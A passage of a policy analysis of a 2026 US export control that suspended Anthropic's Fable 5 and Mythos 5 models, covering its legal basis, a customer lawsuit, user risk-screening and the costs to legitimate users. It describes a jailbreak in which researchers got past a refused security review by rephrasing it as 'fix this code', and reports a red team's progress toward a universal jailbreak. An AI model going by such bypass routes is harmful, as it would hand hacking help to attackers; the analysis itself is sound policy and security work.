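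Commerce's argument has no obvious limit. A GRU officer can borrow an identity in Ohio as well as one in Lyon, and a hostile agency could obtain almost any useful product through an intermediary. If that possibility is enough to justify a control, the words "specific exports" no longer restrict what Commerce can control.

The choice of provision also affected potential licence applicants. An applicant under section 744.22 must supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence end use, and anyone applying on behalf of the Lyon hospital would have had nothing to report. Individual licensing could in principle have distinguished the hospital from an attacker, but under this provision officials start from a presumption of denial.

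The emerging-technology provision fits a worldwide rule better because it is not limited to a list of countries and lets Commerce impose interim controls by notifying a single company. But under the U.S. Code, those controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", meaning through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. Anthropic had released the models three days before the letter, so there cannot have been a comment period on them. Commerce would have to rely on an earlier identification of some broader technology.

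Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, pressed this point in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, what authority it had to skip it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the control had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it. He said an is-informed letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That may well be right for a letter under section 744.22, but it does not answer the objection under section 4817, where the interagency process determines which technologies Commerce may control.

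A single requirement for all foreign persons is also hard to reconcile with section 4817's instruction to consider potential end uses and end users. The section extends the sanctions-law exemption for "informational materials", such as publications and films, to these controls. One of the arguments in court was over whether a chatbot or its answers could qualify.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

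Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built part of that software on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June, Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC, to have the order set aside. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Anthropic did not join the suit and, when asked about it, pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter.

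Legion mainly argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that it also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Harvard Law Review notes that the complaint also raised the exemption for informational materials. The complaint therefore put before a judge both the general question of whether access is an export and the argument that Commerce had ignored a limit in the section it cited.

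Legion dropped its case once Anthropic had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on the control. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce can use the same grounds again, and the next company to object will have no decision from this case to rely on.

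### A grave flaw or a narrow one

The fullest public version of the officials' case came from David Sacks, formerly the administration's lead adviser on AI and now a co-chair of the President's science advisory council. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his 13 June post, which said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a way through the safeguards that kept the public from using Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. By Sacks's account, the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, but Amodei refused. Officials then imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic had fixed the problem. Sacks added that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and he argued that a bypass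 that made such a weapon usable had to be serious.

Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It said that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped it test the safeguards for thousands of hours before the release, and that nobody had found a technique that opened up the model's hacking abilities in general.

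On 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. When the company tried to get the same demonstration from eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all eight produced it. Anthropic said it had set the filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the only requests Amazon's researchers had got past the filters were within that margin.

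Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and once advised on an international export-control agreement, read Amazon's report after Anthropic gave her a copy. She told Axios that the reaction in Washington seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had obtained the kind of help that people defending a system need every day. She called the controls "heavy handed" and "misguided", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a similar open letter, arguing that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Signing did not require reading the report, so Moussouris's opinion is better evidence of its contents, though she could not judge any other evidence officials may have had.

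Anthropic has the better case on the contents of the report. Eight other models, one of them much smaller, could do what Fable did, and the independent expert who read the report agreed with the company. Anthropic's tests are less reassuring about what others might find by the same route. Officials may have feared that more than what Amazon's researchers had found, because the filters were holding back Mythos's full capabilities. One narrow gap in the filters is only weak evidence of a wide one, especially after so much testing, but officials had received the report just a day earlier and might reasonably have wanted time to check.

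Kessler later told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's testing centre for AI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, weakness in the original safeguards would be an odd reason for an emergency order, and officials probably had some further concern.

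One possible reason for the control is concern about China. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the bypass. Semafor also reported that officials were worried about a Mythos partner with close ties to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company. The worry about the partner would be a reason to cut off that company, but it has little to do with Fable's filters.

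The two sides differ less about whether Anthropic refused to act. Anthropic does not deny in either of its statements that it declined to withdraw Fable 5 on the Friday, but complains that nobody showed it why it should. Uren faults both sides. He argues that a company should simply agree when officials ask it to reassess its safeguards, and that a government should have a better way of finding dangerous models than phone calls from Amazon's chief executive.

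### Why Americans lost access too

The shutdown was broader than the order. Under the order, a hospital in Ohio could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but the hospital in Lyon could not. The Ohio hospital also lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two apart and risked prosecution if it guessed wrong. A provider that had already verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving its American users.

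Commerce still bears some responsibility for the shutdown being broader than its order. It gave Anthropic no time to build a nationality check. Sacks and Anthropic both say that officials had also spent that Friday asking for a complete withdrawal. The shutdown gave them that withdrawal, which they could not readily have ordered under export law. Even if nobody at Commerce foresaw this effect, the department knew of it by the next morning and kept the control on Fable 5 in place until 30 June.

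Better identity checks would have solved only part of the problem, because Commerce chose to cover all foreign persons. Even if Anthropic had known every user's nationality, it would still have had to cut off the Lyon hospital, Legion's Canadian developers and its own foreign engineers, while an American criminal would have kept his account. Commerce's choice also affected the American organisations that used Mythos 5, many of which presumably employ foreigners, and the second letter had to exempt those employees expressly.

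### The order under the four-part test

The control's aim is the easiest part to defend, because keeping a powerful hacking tool away from hostile intelligence agencies is a legitimate purpose. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Critics doubted that this was the real purpose. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the company was suing over it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the control. Senator Mark Warner asked whether hostility towards Anthropic was behind it. Sacks denied any connection. In support of his denial, officials also asked OpenAI that month to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and Commerce lifted the control on Anthropic fairly quickly. The public record supports a legitimate aim, though internal documents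 could show otherwise.

Whether the order served that aim depends heavily on unpublished evidence. It kept foreign agencies from using these two models for a time. That would have reduced their ability to attack only if the bypass gave them something they could not get from another model, and in Anthropic's tests it did not. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This makes sense if the bypass exposed Mythos's full abilities, but not if it exposed only what GPT-5.5 could already do. Rozenshtein says that to justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards were insufficient.

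The third question, whether a milder measure would have done as well, has to be asked of each part of the order separately. The coverage of Anthropic's own foreign staff is the hardest part to justify. As Rozenshtein points out, it could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A flaw in the public filters did not make those employees more dangerous, and Commerce exempted them two weeks later. Most Mythos 5 partners are in a similar position, because they already had the model with few safeguards and a bypass of Fable's filters gave them little new. Commerce could have suspended any partner it distrusted and left the others alone. Neither part of the order looks necessary on the public record, although evidence of a wider leak from the partners could change the answer for them.

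For Fable 5, the obvious milder measure was a deadline to fix the flaw while the model stayed online. Anthropic had a new filter ready within three weeks. A deadline would have been enough if the flaw was as narrow as Anthropic described, but if it was as grave as Sacks described, three weeks of exposure would have been far worse than a shutdown. Officials say they asked for a fix first, which counts in their favour. But if the Anthropic source is right, they gave the company 90 minutes and no technical details, which was not a realistic chance to make one. Whether a deadline would have worked as well as a shutdown therefore depends on evidence that the government did not disclose.

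The last question is whether the benefit outweighs the burden. Anthropic says it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the danger. Part of their loss came from the missing nationality check, but Commerce should be held responsible for the loss to at least the foreign users it named, and to American users once it knew they were affected. The benefit is unknown. If the bypass exposed only what other models could do, the benefit was close to nothing, and even a modest burden would outweigh it.

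European courts give governments wide discretion on security, so one might well accept a pause of a few days while officials checked an alarming report from a credible source, but a longer pause needed a stronger justification. Once testers had the report and could repeat its results on other models, Commerce needed evidence of a more serious flaw to justify keeping Fable 5 offline for everyone abroad. It published no such evidence.

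## How users can be sorted by risk, and how often the sorting errs

The June order sorted users only by whether they were foreign persons. A provider or licensing officer could also consider users' location, employer, what identity they can prove, their stated purpose and how they use the model. All of these are imperfect evidence of danger. Because very few users are dangerous, even a rule that rarely errs can cut off far more harmless people than dangerous ones.

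### What makes a user high-risk

A user's risk depends on intent, skill, the chance of diversion and the scale of access. Intent separates the hospital programmer from the person who wants to break into her network. A model probably helps people of intermediate skill most, because a complete beginner may be unable to use what it provides and an expert may hardly need it. That middle group grows as models do more of the work.

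Diversion means the capability reaches someone else. A software company with no bad intentions may still resell access to customers it has never checked, or have its login stolen. Scale covers how much someone uses the model and what kind of access they have. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes matching the checks on AI company staff to the harm each person's access could cause. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and a search of government lists. Those who test unreleased models for hacking or weapons abilities would also have their foreign contacts reviewed, and the few who could copy the weights would get the strictest vetting.

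Intent and the chance of diversion mainly affect how likely harm is, while skill and scale mainly affect how bad it would be. A provider has to estimate all four from the outside.

### Nationality as a proxy

American export law already relies on nationality for deemed exports, so a change in legal status can change how it treats someone. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule stops applying to an engineer who becomes a permanent resident of the United States, although she is the same person with the same contacts.

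Officials have argued for decades over whether this makes sense. In 2005 the Commerce Department asked for comments on a recommendation to use a person's country of birth instead of citizenship. The department received 311 responses, almost all opposed, and dropped the idea in 2006, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee then reviewed the whole rule. Its report, *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), opens with a remark by McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, that people who guard toothbrushes as carefully as diamonds will probably lose more diamonds.

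Export Law Blog's *Toothbrushes and Diamonds* quotes the committee's example of two British citizens born in Iran, one who moved to Britain shortly after birth and one who grew up in Iran and became British only recently. The rule hardly distinguished between them, and the committee thought officials should consider where a person had lived throughout their life. The National Foreign Trade Council objected that vetting people this way would be like processing top-secret clearances for thousands of foreigners.

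That objection is also the best argument for using nationality, because a passport shows it and nobody has to judge anyone's loyalty. Nationality is also some evidence of risk, but that evidence doesn't support one rule for all foreign persons. A hostile government can more easily put pressure on its own citizens, especially those with family at home, which supports a rule for a few countries. American prosecutors can more easily reach an attacker in Ohio than one abroad, but this supports a rule based on where people are, since police can arrest a Canadian in Ohio as easily as an American.

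According to Just Security, section 126.18 of the ITAR, the American arms export rules, sometimes lets an organisation give employees access to arms data after screening them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties. Nationality alone does not rule them out. But the ITAR still has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, so screening for contacts has not replaced nationality everywhere. This screening is also too slow for a service with millions of customers.

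Even the simpler check is slow if the provider has not prepared for it. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka links Anthropic's lack of nationality data in June to the company's emphasis on privacy. Asking users their nationality at login would not have been enough either. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, explains in its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents. A bank's coding tool could send a foreign contractor's work to Fable even though the contractor has no account with Anthropic. The provider would need its business customers to check their own staff as well to apply a nationality rule fully.

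### Location, employer and identity

A provider can estimate a user's location from their internet connection almost immediately. Anthropic may ban an account created from an unsupported location, according to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. This can lead it to ban a traveller or an aid worker and miss a user who disguises their location.

Location checks work better for chips than for people. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate one method of locating AI chips as highly effective. The method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server, and a secret key built into the chip proves which chip is answering. A person has no such key, so the provider can at best learn where a connection comes from, and the person using it may be acting for someone elsewhere.

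A person's employer is better evidence of what they need the model for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites US guidance that companies making DNA to order should verify that a customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community, and suggests similar checks for AI models with dangerous abilities. Freelancers, students and independent researchers would have trouble passing such checks. Wybitul (2025) acknowledges in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that scientists in countries that do not issue the required certificates would too.

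A user with a respectable employer can also be dangerous, either because the employee is dishonest or because the company is a front. Software can search sanctions lists quickly, but tracing who really owns a company takes longer. Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough customer checks of this kind as moderately effective, because a sophisticated buyer can still evade them. Their ratings are their own judgement, not test results.

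Wybitul puts the one-time cost of checking an identity document at under $2 per user and sees the main benefits as deterrence and a record for investigators. A verified name also makes it harder for a banned user to return. However, a provider can't judge intent from a name unless it is already on a list, so a first-time attacker with a valid passport will pass. The check may also exclude legitimate users who lack documents, such as some refugees.

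### Stated purpose and observed behaviour

Asking users what they want the model for takes seconds, but they can easily make up an answer. The bank's security tester and the attacker can both write that they have permission to test a network. Avellar and Grunewald give their lowest rating to comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business, because an adversary with moderate resources can defeat this check. The answer is much better evidence when someone else confirms it. The bank could vouch for its tester, but that might take days and would not help a volunteer who looks for flaws in free software.

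In biology, even a full and honest description may not show how risky a user is. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone looking for a poison might begin with similar questions.

Observed behaviour is the most direct evidence of risk, because it is what the user actually does. The provider can examine a request as it arrives, without documents. But a single request may be ambiguous, and *Magnet* (2026) finds that checking one conversation at a time misses people who spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking conversations. The paper recommends tracking what a user has got the model to produce over time. That takes longer, requires the provider to keep more data about every user, and does not help with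 new accounts.

Sorting users by behaviour most often misjudges people whose honest work resembles an attack. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* acknowledges that its monitoring may sometimes flag legitimate security research or defensive work. If a business customer does not give each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole organisation because of one person's activity. After the June control, Anthropic's new filter blocked Amazon's technique but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

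Advertising platforms have the same difficulty when they look for hijacked business accounts. In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026), an AI agent raised 138 false alarms, 109 of them about legitimate businesses that had changed their adverts, language or target country. A version with an extra stage of analysis cut the false alarms to 41, including 32 of this type, and missed 17 of the 50 hijacked accounts. A simpler statistical method raised only 20 false alarms but missed 31 of the 50, so anyone choosing between these systems has to decide which mistake is worse.

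### Why most alarms are false

The share of flagged users who are harmless depends on the test's accuracy and on the base rate, which is the share of all users who are dangerous. Suppose a test flags every dangerous user and 1% of harmless users. If half of all users are dangerous, nearly everyone flagged is dangerous. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the test flags about 100 harmless users for every dangerous one.

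*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect in detectors that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. Given a random attack and a random harmless run, one detector ranked the attack as more suspicious about 88% of the time, a good result by the usual measure. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every real one when attacks made up 2% of runs. The researchers calculated that if attacks made up 0.1% of runs, only one alarm in 250 would be real.

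The detector also flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. Security testers would be hard negatives for a hacking filter because their legitimate work resembles an attack. The study concerned software agents, so its error rates do not carry over to human users, but a provider that tests its screen only on ordinary customers will underestimate how often it flags such professionals.

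AI companies have not yet published figures that show how often they misjudge users. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but this is not a false-positive rate, because the bans cover every kind of violation, some innocent users never appeal, and the calculation would also need the number of legitimate accounts.

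### When a restriction is worth it

A simple formula shows how sure a provider should be before cutting someone off. Let *p* be the chance that the user is high-risk. Let *H* be the extra harm that a high-risk user could do with the model, beyond what the best substitute would allow, and let *B* be the benefit that a legitimate user would lose. Cutting the user off prevents an expected harm of *p* × *H*. It costs an expected benefit of (1 − *p*) × *B*, because the user is legitimate with probability 1 − *p*. The restriction is worth it if

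*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If *B* is $1,000 and *H* is $10 million, the threshold is about one in 10,000. The provider should then cut off a user who is 99.9% likely to be harmless, because the 0.1% chance that the user is an attacker is ten times the threshold. If *H* is $1 million, the threshold rises to about one in 1,000. If the attacker could do as much damage with a substitute, *H* is zero and no restriction is worthwhile, even for a dangerous user.

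Not everyone accepts that only the extra harm should count. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts this approach with one in which a government controls any model that has a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. The second approach is easier to administer because officials don't have to track every rival model. The better argument for it is that a capability can't be taken back once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. That is a good reason for officials to assume a higher *H* while they are unsure whether substitutes are just as good, but it no longer applies once they know that they are.

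### An example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. A provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to high-risk users. Foreigners hold 600,000 of the accounts, including 80 of the high-risk ones. A ban on foreign accounts stops those 80 high-risk users and blocks 599,920 legitimate users. A screen based on several signals catches 90% of high-risk users and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, so it stops 90 high-risk users and blocks 9,999 legitimate ones.

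The table shows the harm prevented minus the benefit lost, for two values of *H*. The last three rows also subtract $20 per account for checking users, or $20 million in all.

| Measure | High-risk users stopped | Legitimate users blocked | Net if *H* = $10 million | Net if *H* = $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down for everyone | 100 | 999,900 | about zero | −$900 million |
| Ban on foreign accounts | 80 | 599,920 | +$200 million | −$520 million |
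| Screen that catches 90% | 90 | 9,999 | +$890 million | +$80 million |
| Ban, with checks | 80 | 599,920 | +$180 million | −$540 million |
| Screen that catches 90%, with checks | 90 | 9,999 | +$870 million | +$60 million |
| Screen that catches 5%, with checks | 5 | 9,999 | +$20 million | −$25 million |

With *H* at $10 million, the ban does more good than harm, so it passes the fourth question of the proportionality test, whether the benefit outweighs the burden. One foreign account in 7,500 is high-risk, which is just above the threshold, compared with one American account in 20,000, so nationality is real evidence of risk here. The ban still fails the third question because the screen, a milder measure, stops ten more high-risk users and blocks one-sixtieth as many legitimate ones. With *H* at $1 million, the ban fails the fourth question too.

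The provider can apply the ban only if it knows which users are foreign. Otherwise it may have to shut down for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. In the example, a shutdown for everyone removes the ban's entire net benefit, even at the higher value of *H*.

The $20 checks make little difference to a good screen. Twenty dollars is ten times Wybitul's estimate for an identity check, which leaves room for some human review. The provider could also save money by checking only users who ask about sensitive subjects. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

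The share of high-risk users that the screen catches matters much more. At 5%, the screen is barely worth having when *H* is $10 million, and the ban does much better. When *H* is $1 million, neither is worth having, and the provider should restrict no one. With checks included and *H* at $10 million, the screen must catch about 21% of high-risk users to match the ban's net benefit. Between 21% and 80%, the screen stops fewer dangerous people than the ban, so the ban passes the third question, but the screen does better on the fourth.

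A screen could make many more mistakes than the table assumes and still compare well with the ban. Suppose it caught 80% of high-risk users and flagged 20% of legitimate ones, roughly like the detector of hijacked agents. It would stop as many high-risk users as the ban and block a third as many legitimate users. With *H* at $1 million, however, it would lose $140 million after checks.

The example assumes that no foreign attacker evades the ban by using an American account. If more than a quarter of the 80 did, the ban would do more harm than good, even with *H* at $10 million and no checking costs. A fair comparison has to allow for evasion of both the ban and the screen, since people who can borrow an identity to get round the ban may also be able to fool the screen.

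### What the sum leaves out

The formula totals gains and losses regardless of who bears them. The 9,999 people whom the screen blocks would be an unrepresentative 1%, because many would be security testers and biologists, who need the model more than most. If each blocked person lost $10,000 rather than $1,000, the good screen with checks would lose $30 million instead of gaining $60 million when *H* is $1 million. People blocked for their nationality have a different complaint. They did nothing to attract suspicion and cannot remove it, whereas someone flagged for a strange request can at least explain the request.

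*H* is also an average, which makes it a poor guide when one user in a hundred might cause a catastrophe. At an *H* of $10 billion, the threshold is one in 10 million, and a provider could hardly be that sure of anyone. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew that most of the people asking were harmless, but misuse could be catastrophic. However, it restricted a subject instead of a group of people and sent the blocked questions to a weaker model, so each user lost much less than the whole service. By August it had refined the filter, cutting these diversions by about 85% in its tests, though it still blocked professional work in fields such as virology.

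The base rate is the hardest figure to find. A provider can count the dangerous users it catches but not those it misses, and a government agency may know of a few cases without knowing how typical they are. If the example had ten high-risk users instead of 100, with eight of them foreign, the ban would lose $520 million even with *H* at $10 million, before any checking costs. The good screen would still gain $60 million after the cost of its checks. A screen with those error rates beats the ban at any base rate, because it stops a larger share of dangerous users and blocks a smaller share of the rest. The case for the screen therefore depends less on how many dangerous users there are than on whether it can catch most of them, including those who know about it and try to evade it.

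## What restriction costs legitimate users

In the invented example, each legitimate user who lost the model lost $1,000. The June 2026 shutdown is the best real evidence of the size of such losses, but hardly anyone measured them. The public record consists mostly of predictions and of statements by people who wanted the models back, with a few documented interruptions. The losses also varied widely between groups.

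### Cyber defenders

The best figure on what defenders gain comes from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Krikorian is Mozilla's chief technology officer and was arguing against the shutdown, but the figure is specific and concerns a public product.

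Anthropic said its other models were unaffected by the order, so organisations that already had Mythos Preview presumably kept it and lost only the improvement in Mythos 5. Organisations new to Mythos may have lost more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told the outlet that companies had been using the model to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the halt left them less time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. This is an expert's judgement, not backed by a count of the vulnerabilities that went unfound.

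Far more defenders had access to Fable 5, whose filters already sent hacking requests to an older model. They never had the full abilities of Mythos, but they could ask Fable to repair code, and this ordinary use had alarmed officials. In Amazon's test, as described by the Washington think tank CEPA, researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added code with planted flaws, and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused, so they asked it to "fix this code" instead, which is much the same request the hospital programmer in Lyon would make.

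### The experts' letter

On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The number of signatories grew after publication. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported 54 signatories at first. SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives, and NDTV reported more than 150 nearly a week after the order.

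The signatories asked the government to lift the control and to commit to an "open, scientific and transparent" way of assessing AI risks. They accepted that the government might restrict AI, but only "to the minimal extent necessary" to keep the American public safe. This condition is close to the third question of the proportionality test.

The letter is good evidence of what many experienced people in the industry thought, but weak evidence of how much harm the order did. It gives no figures, and some of the signatories run companies that sell security products and might use these models in them. SC Media reports that Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, said the letter's statements "contradict each other". The signatories said that other models, including a Chinese one, could do the same work as Fable 5, but also that the order had taken the best tools from defenders. If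 GPT-5.5 is an adequate replacement for attackers, defenders can switch to it too. Korman added that most defenders could not get Mythos anyway.

Separating easy tasks from hard ones resolves part of the contradiction. Several models can do the routine code review in Amazon's report, but Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting difficult flaws. In that case, the serious loss fell mainly on the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing. Most other defenders lost a coding assistant that they could replace with a slightly worse one.

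### Why 18 days can matter

A person who uses a model to draft letters can wait 18 days and carry on. But if a defender has an unpatched system, an attacker may find the flaw during the wait, and restoring access to the model does not undo a break-in.

Suppose the hospital in Lyon has a security flaw that Fable 5 would have helped it fix on the first day of the shutdown. If an attacker has a 0.5% chance each day of finding and using the flaw (an invented figure), an 18-day delay gives the attacker about a 9% chance of using it before the hospital fixes it. Losing its patient records would harm the hospital far more than losing 18 days' use of a subscription.

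The delay matters only if the hospital was waiting for the model, and often it is waiting for something else. Krikorian reports that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and 97 of the flaws had a patch. With nearly 1,500 known flaws still open, a pause in finding new ones makes little difference. Krikorian argues that the shortage is of people who can sort through the reports and write patches. A good model can help with patching too, so losing it may still slow the work.

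In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. The attacks they reviewed exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. A hospital can change its default passwords without AI. They therefore think the danger of losing access to frontier models lies mostly in the future and will grow as the models improve. This seems right for June 2026, when the average defender probably lost little, though a few may have lost a great deal.

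They also expect the loss to be uneven. Organisations with few staff and old systems already face better-equipped attackers and have trouble adopting new defences. They argue that a country that cannot get the best models is in the same position if its adversaries can get them.

### Foreign staff in American organisations

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the company's best models. According to NDTV's summary of New York Times reporting, managers gave them changing explanations. Some first heard that foreign companies could gain access to the models, and others later heard about a serious vulnerability. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee wrote. These messages are direct evidence of confusion and distress, but not of how much work stopped or whether anybody resigned.

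Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own models. The figures don't support that conclusion, because many foreign-born engineers have become citizens or permanent residents, who are not foreign persons under the export rules, and some people who trained abroad are Americans. The true share locked out is lower, though it could still include people a laboratory can't easily replace.

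Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the day after the order that it would convince many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. Any later fall in numbers would be hard to attribute to the order, because fewer researchers were already coming to the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's AI Index for an 89% drop since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving there, most of it before 2026.

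Other employers would have faced the same problem if the control had stayed in place and Anthropic had reopened the models to Americans. The law firm Steptoe notes that global firms might have to decide which lawyers and staff could use which tools by citizenship rather than by role. A university research group with doctoral students from several countries would have to do the same, so only some students could use the model on a shared project. Gloster warned that such a rule would split teams and "push workarounds into less transparent channels". The easiest workaround is for an American colleague to type in the question and pass on the answer, which would leave the provider with a less accurate record of who was using its model.

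### Allied governments and public bodies

The best-documented interruption to a public body was at Britain's AI Security Institute, which lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web. Days earlier, the head of its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, had reported "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, according to The Stack. That progress is stronger evidence of the wide flaw officials feared than anything in Amazon's report. It also makes the institute's exclusion look like a mistake, since its testers were among the people most likely to establish how wide the flaw was.

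The institute was later left out again. Anthropic declined to give it the next Mythos model for testing before its 1 September release, although similar American organisations received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. Commerce had lifted the control by then, so this was the company's choice, and the June order may or may not have influenced it.

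The European Commission accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (The Star, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). The order treated a ministry in Paris and an intelligence agency in Moscow alike, while the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and minerals. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, describes the mood among EU officials as "particularly sour".

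France reacted most strongly. Woodward and Rogoyski report that President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, similarly calls on European states to make control of their digital dependencies a priority. G7 leaders met in France the week after the order, with Anthropic's chief executive among the guests. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the leaders did not discuss the directive and the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

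These reactions show that allied governments felt exposed. They are little evidence of practical damage, and European officials who already wanted home-grown AI could clearly use the episode to argue for it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses in allied countries lost access without notice and usually had no remedy under their contracts. They add that some firms had built the models into their working systems, which stopped in the middle of tasks, but do not say how many.

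### Small firms and American users

Legion, the San Jose company that sued, is the best-known small firm that the shutdown affected. Its Canadian developers lost access to the models they worked with, and it told the court that ground lost to competitors during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact". A company seeking an urgent court order has an incentive to describe its losses as severe, and Legion dropped the case before a judge could assess the claim.

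There is also reason to doubt that the harm was "existential". Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* argues that this limited the immediate effect on organisations. Legion could presumably have gone back to the Claude model it had used the week before. The same order would have done much more damage after a year, because customers would have designed their products around the model.

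Moving to another model takes work even when the other model is good. Gartner, which advises large companies on technology, told customers not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to an older model. It advised them to list every process that used Fable or Mythos, decide which could run on an alternative, and stop those that could not tolerate lower quality or different behaviour. Some tasks might have to go back to people. A small firm can suffer more than a bank from the same interruption, even if it uses the model less, because the bank has a department for this work while the small firm has to take its few programmers off its product.

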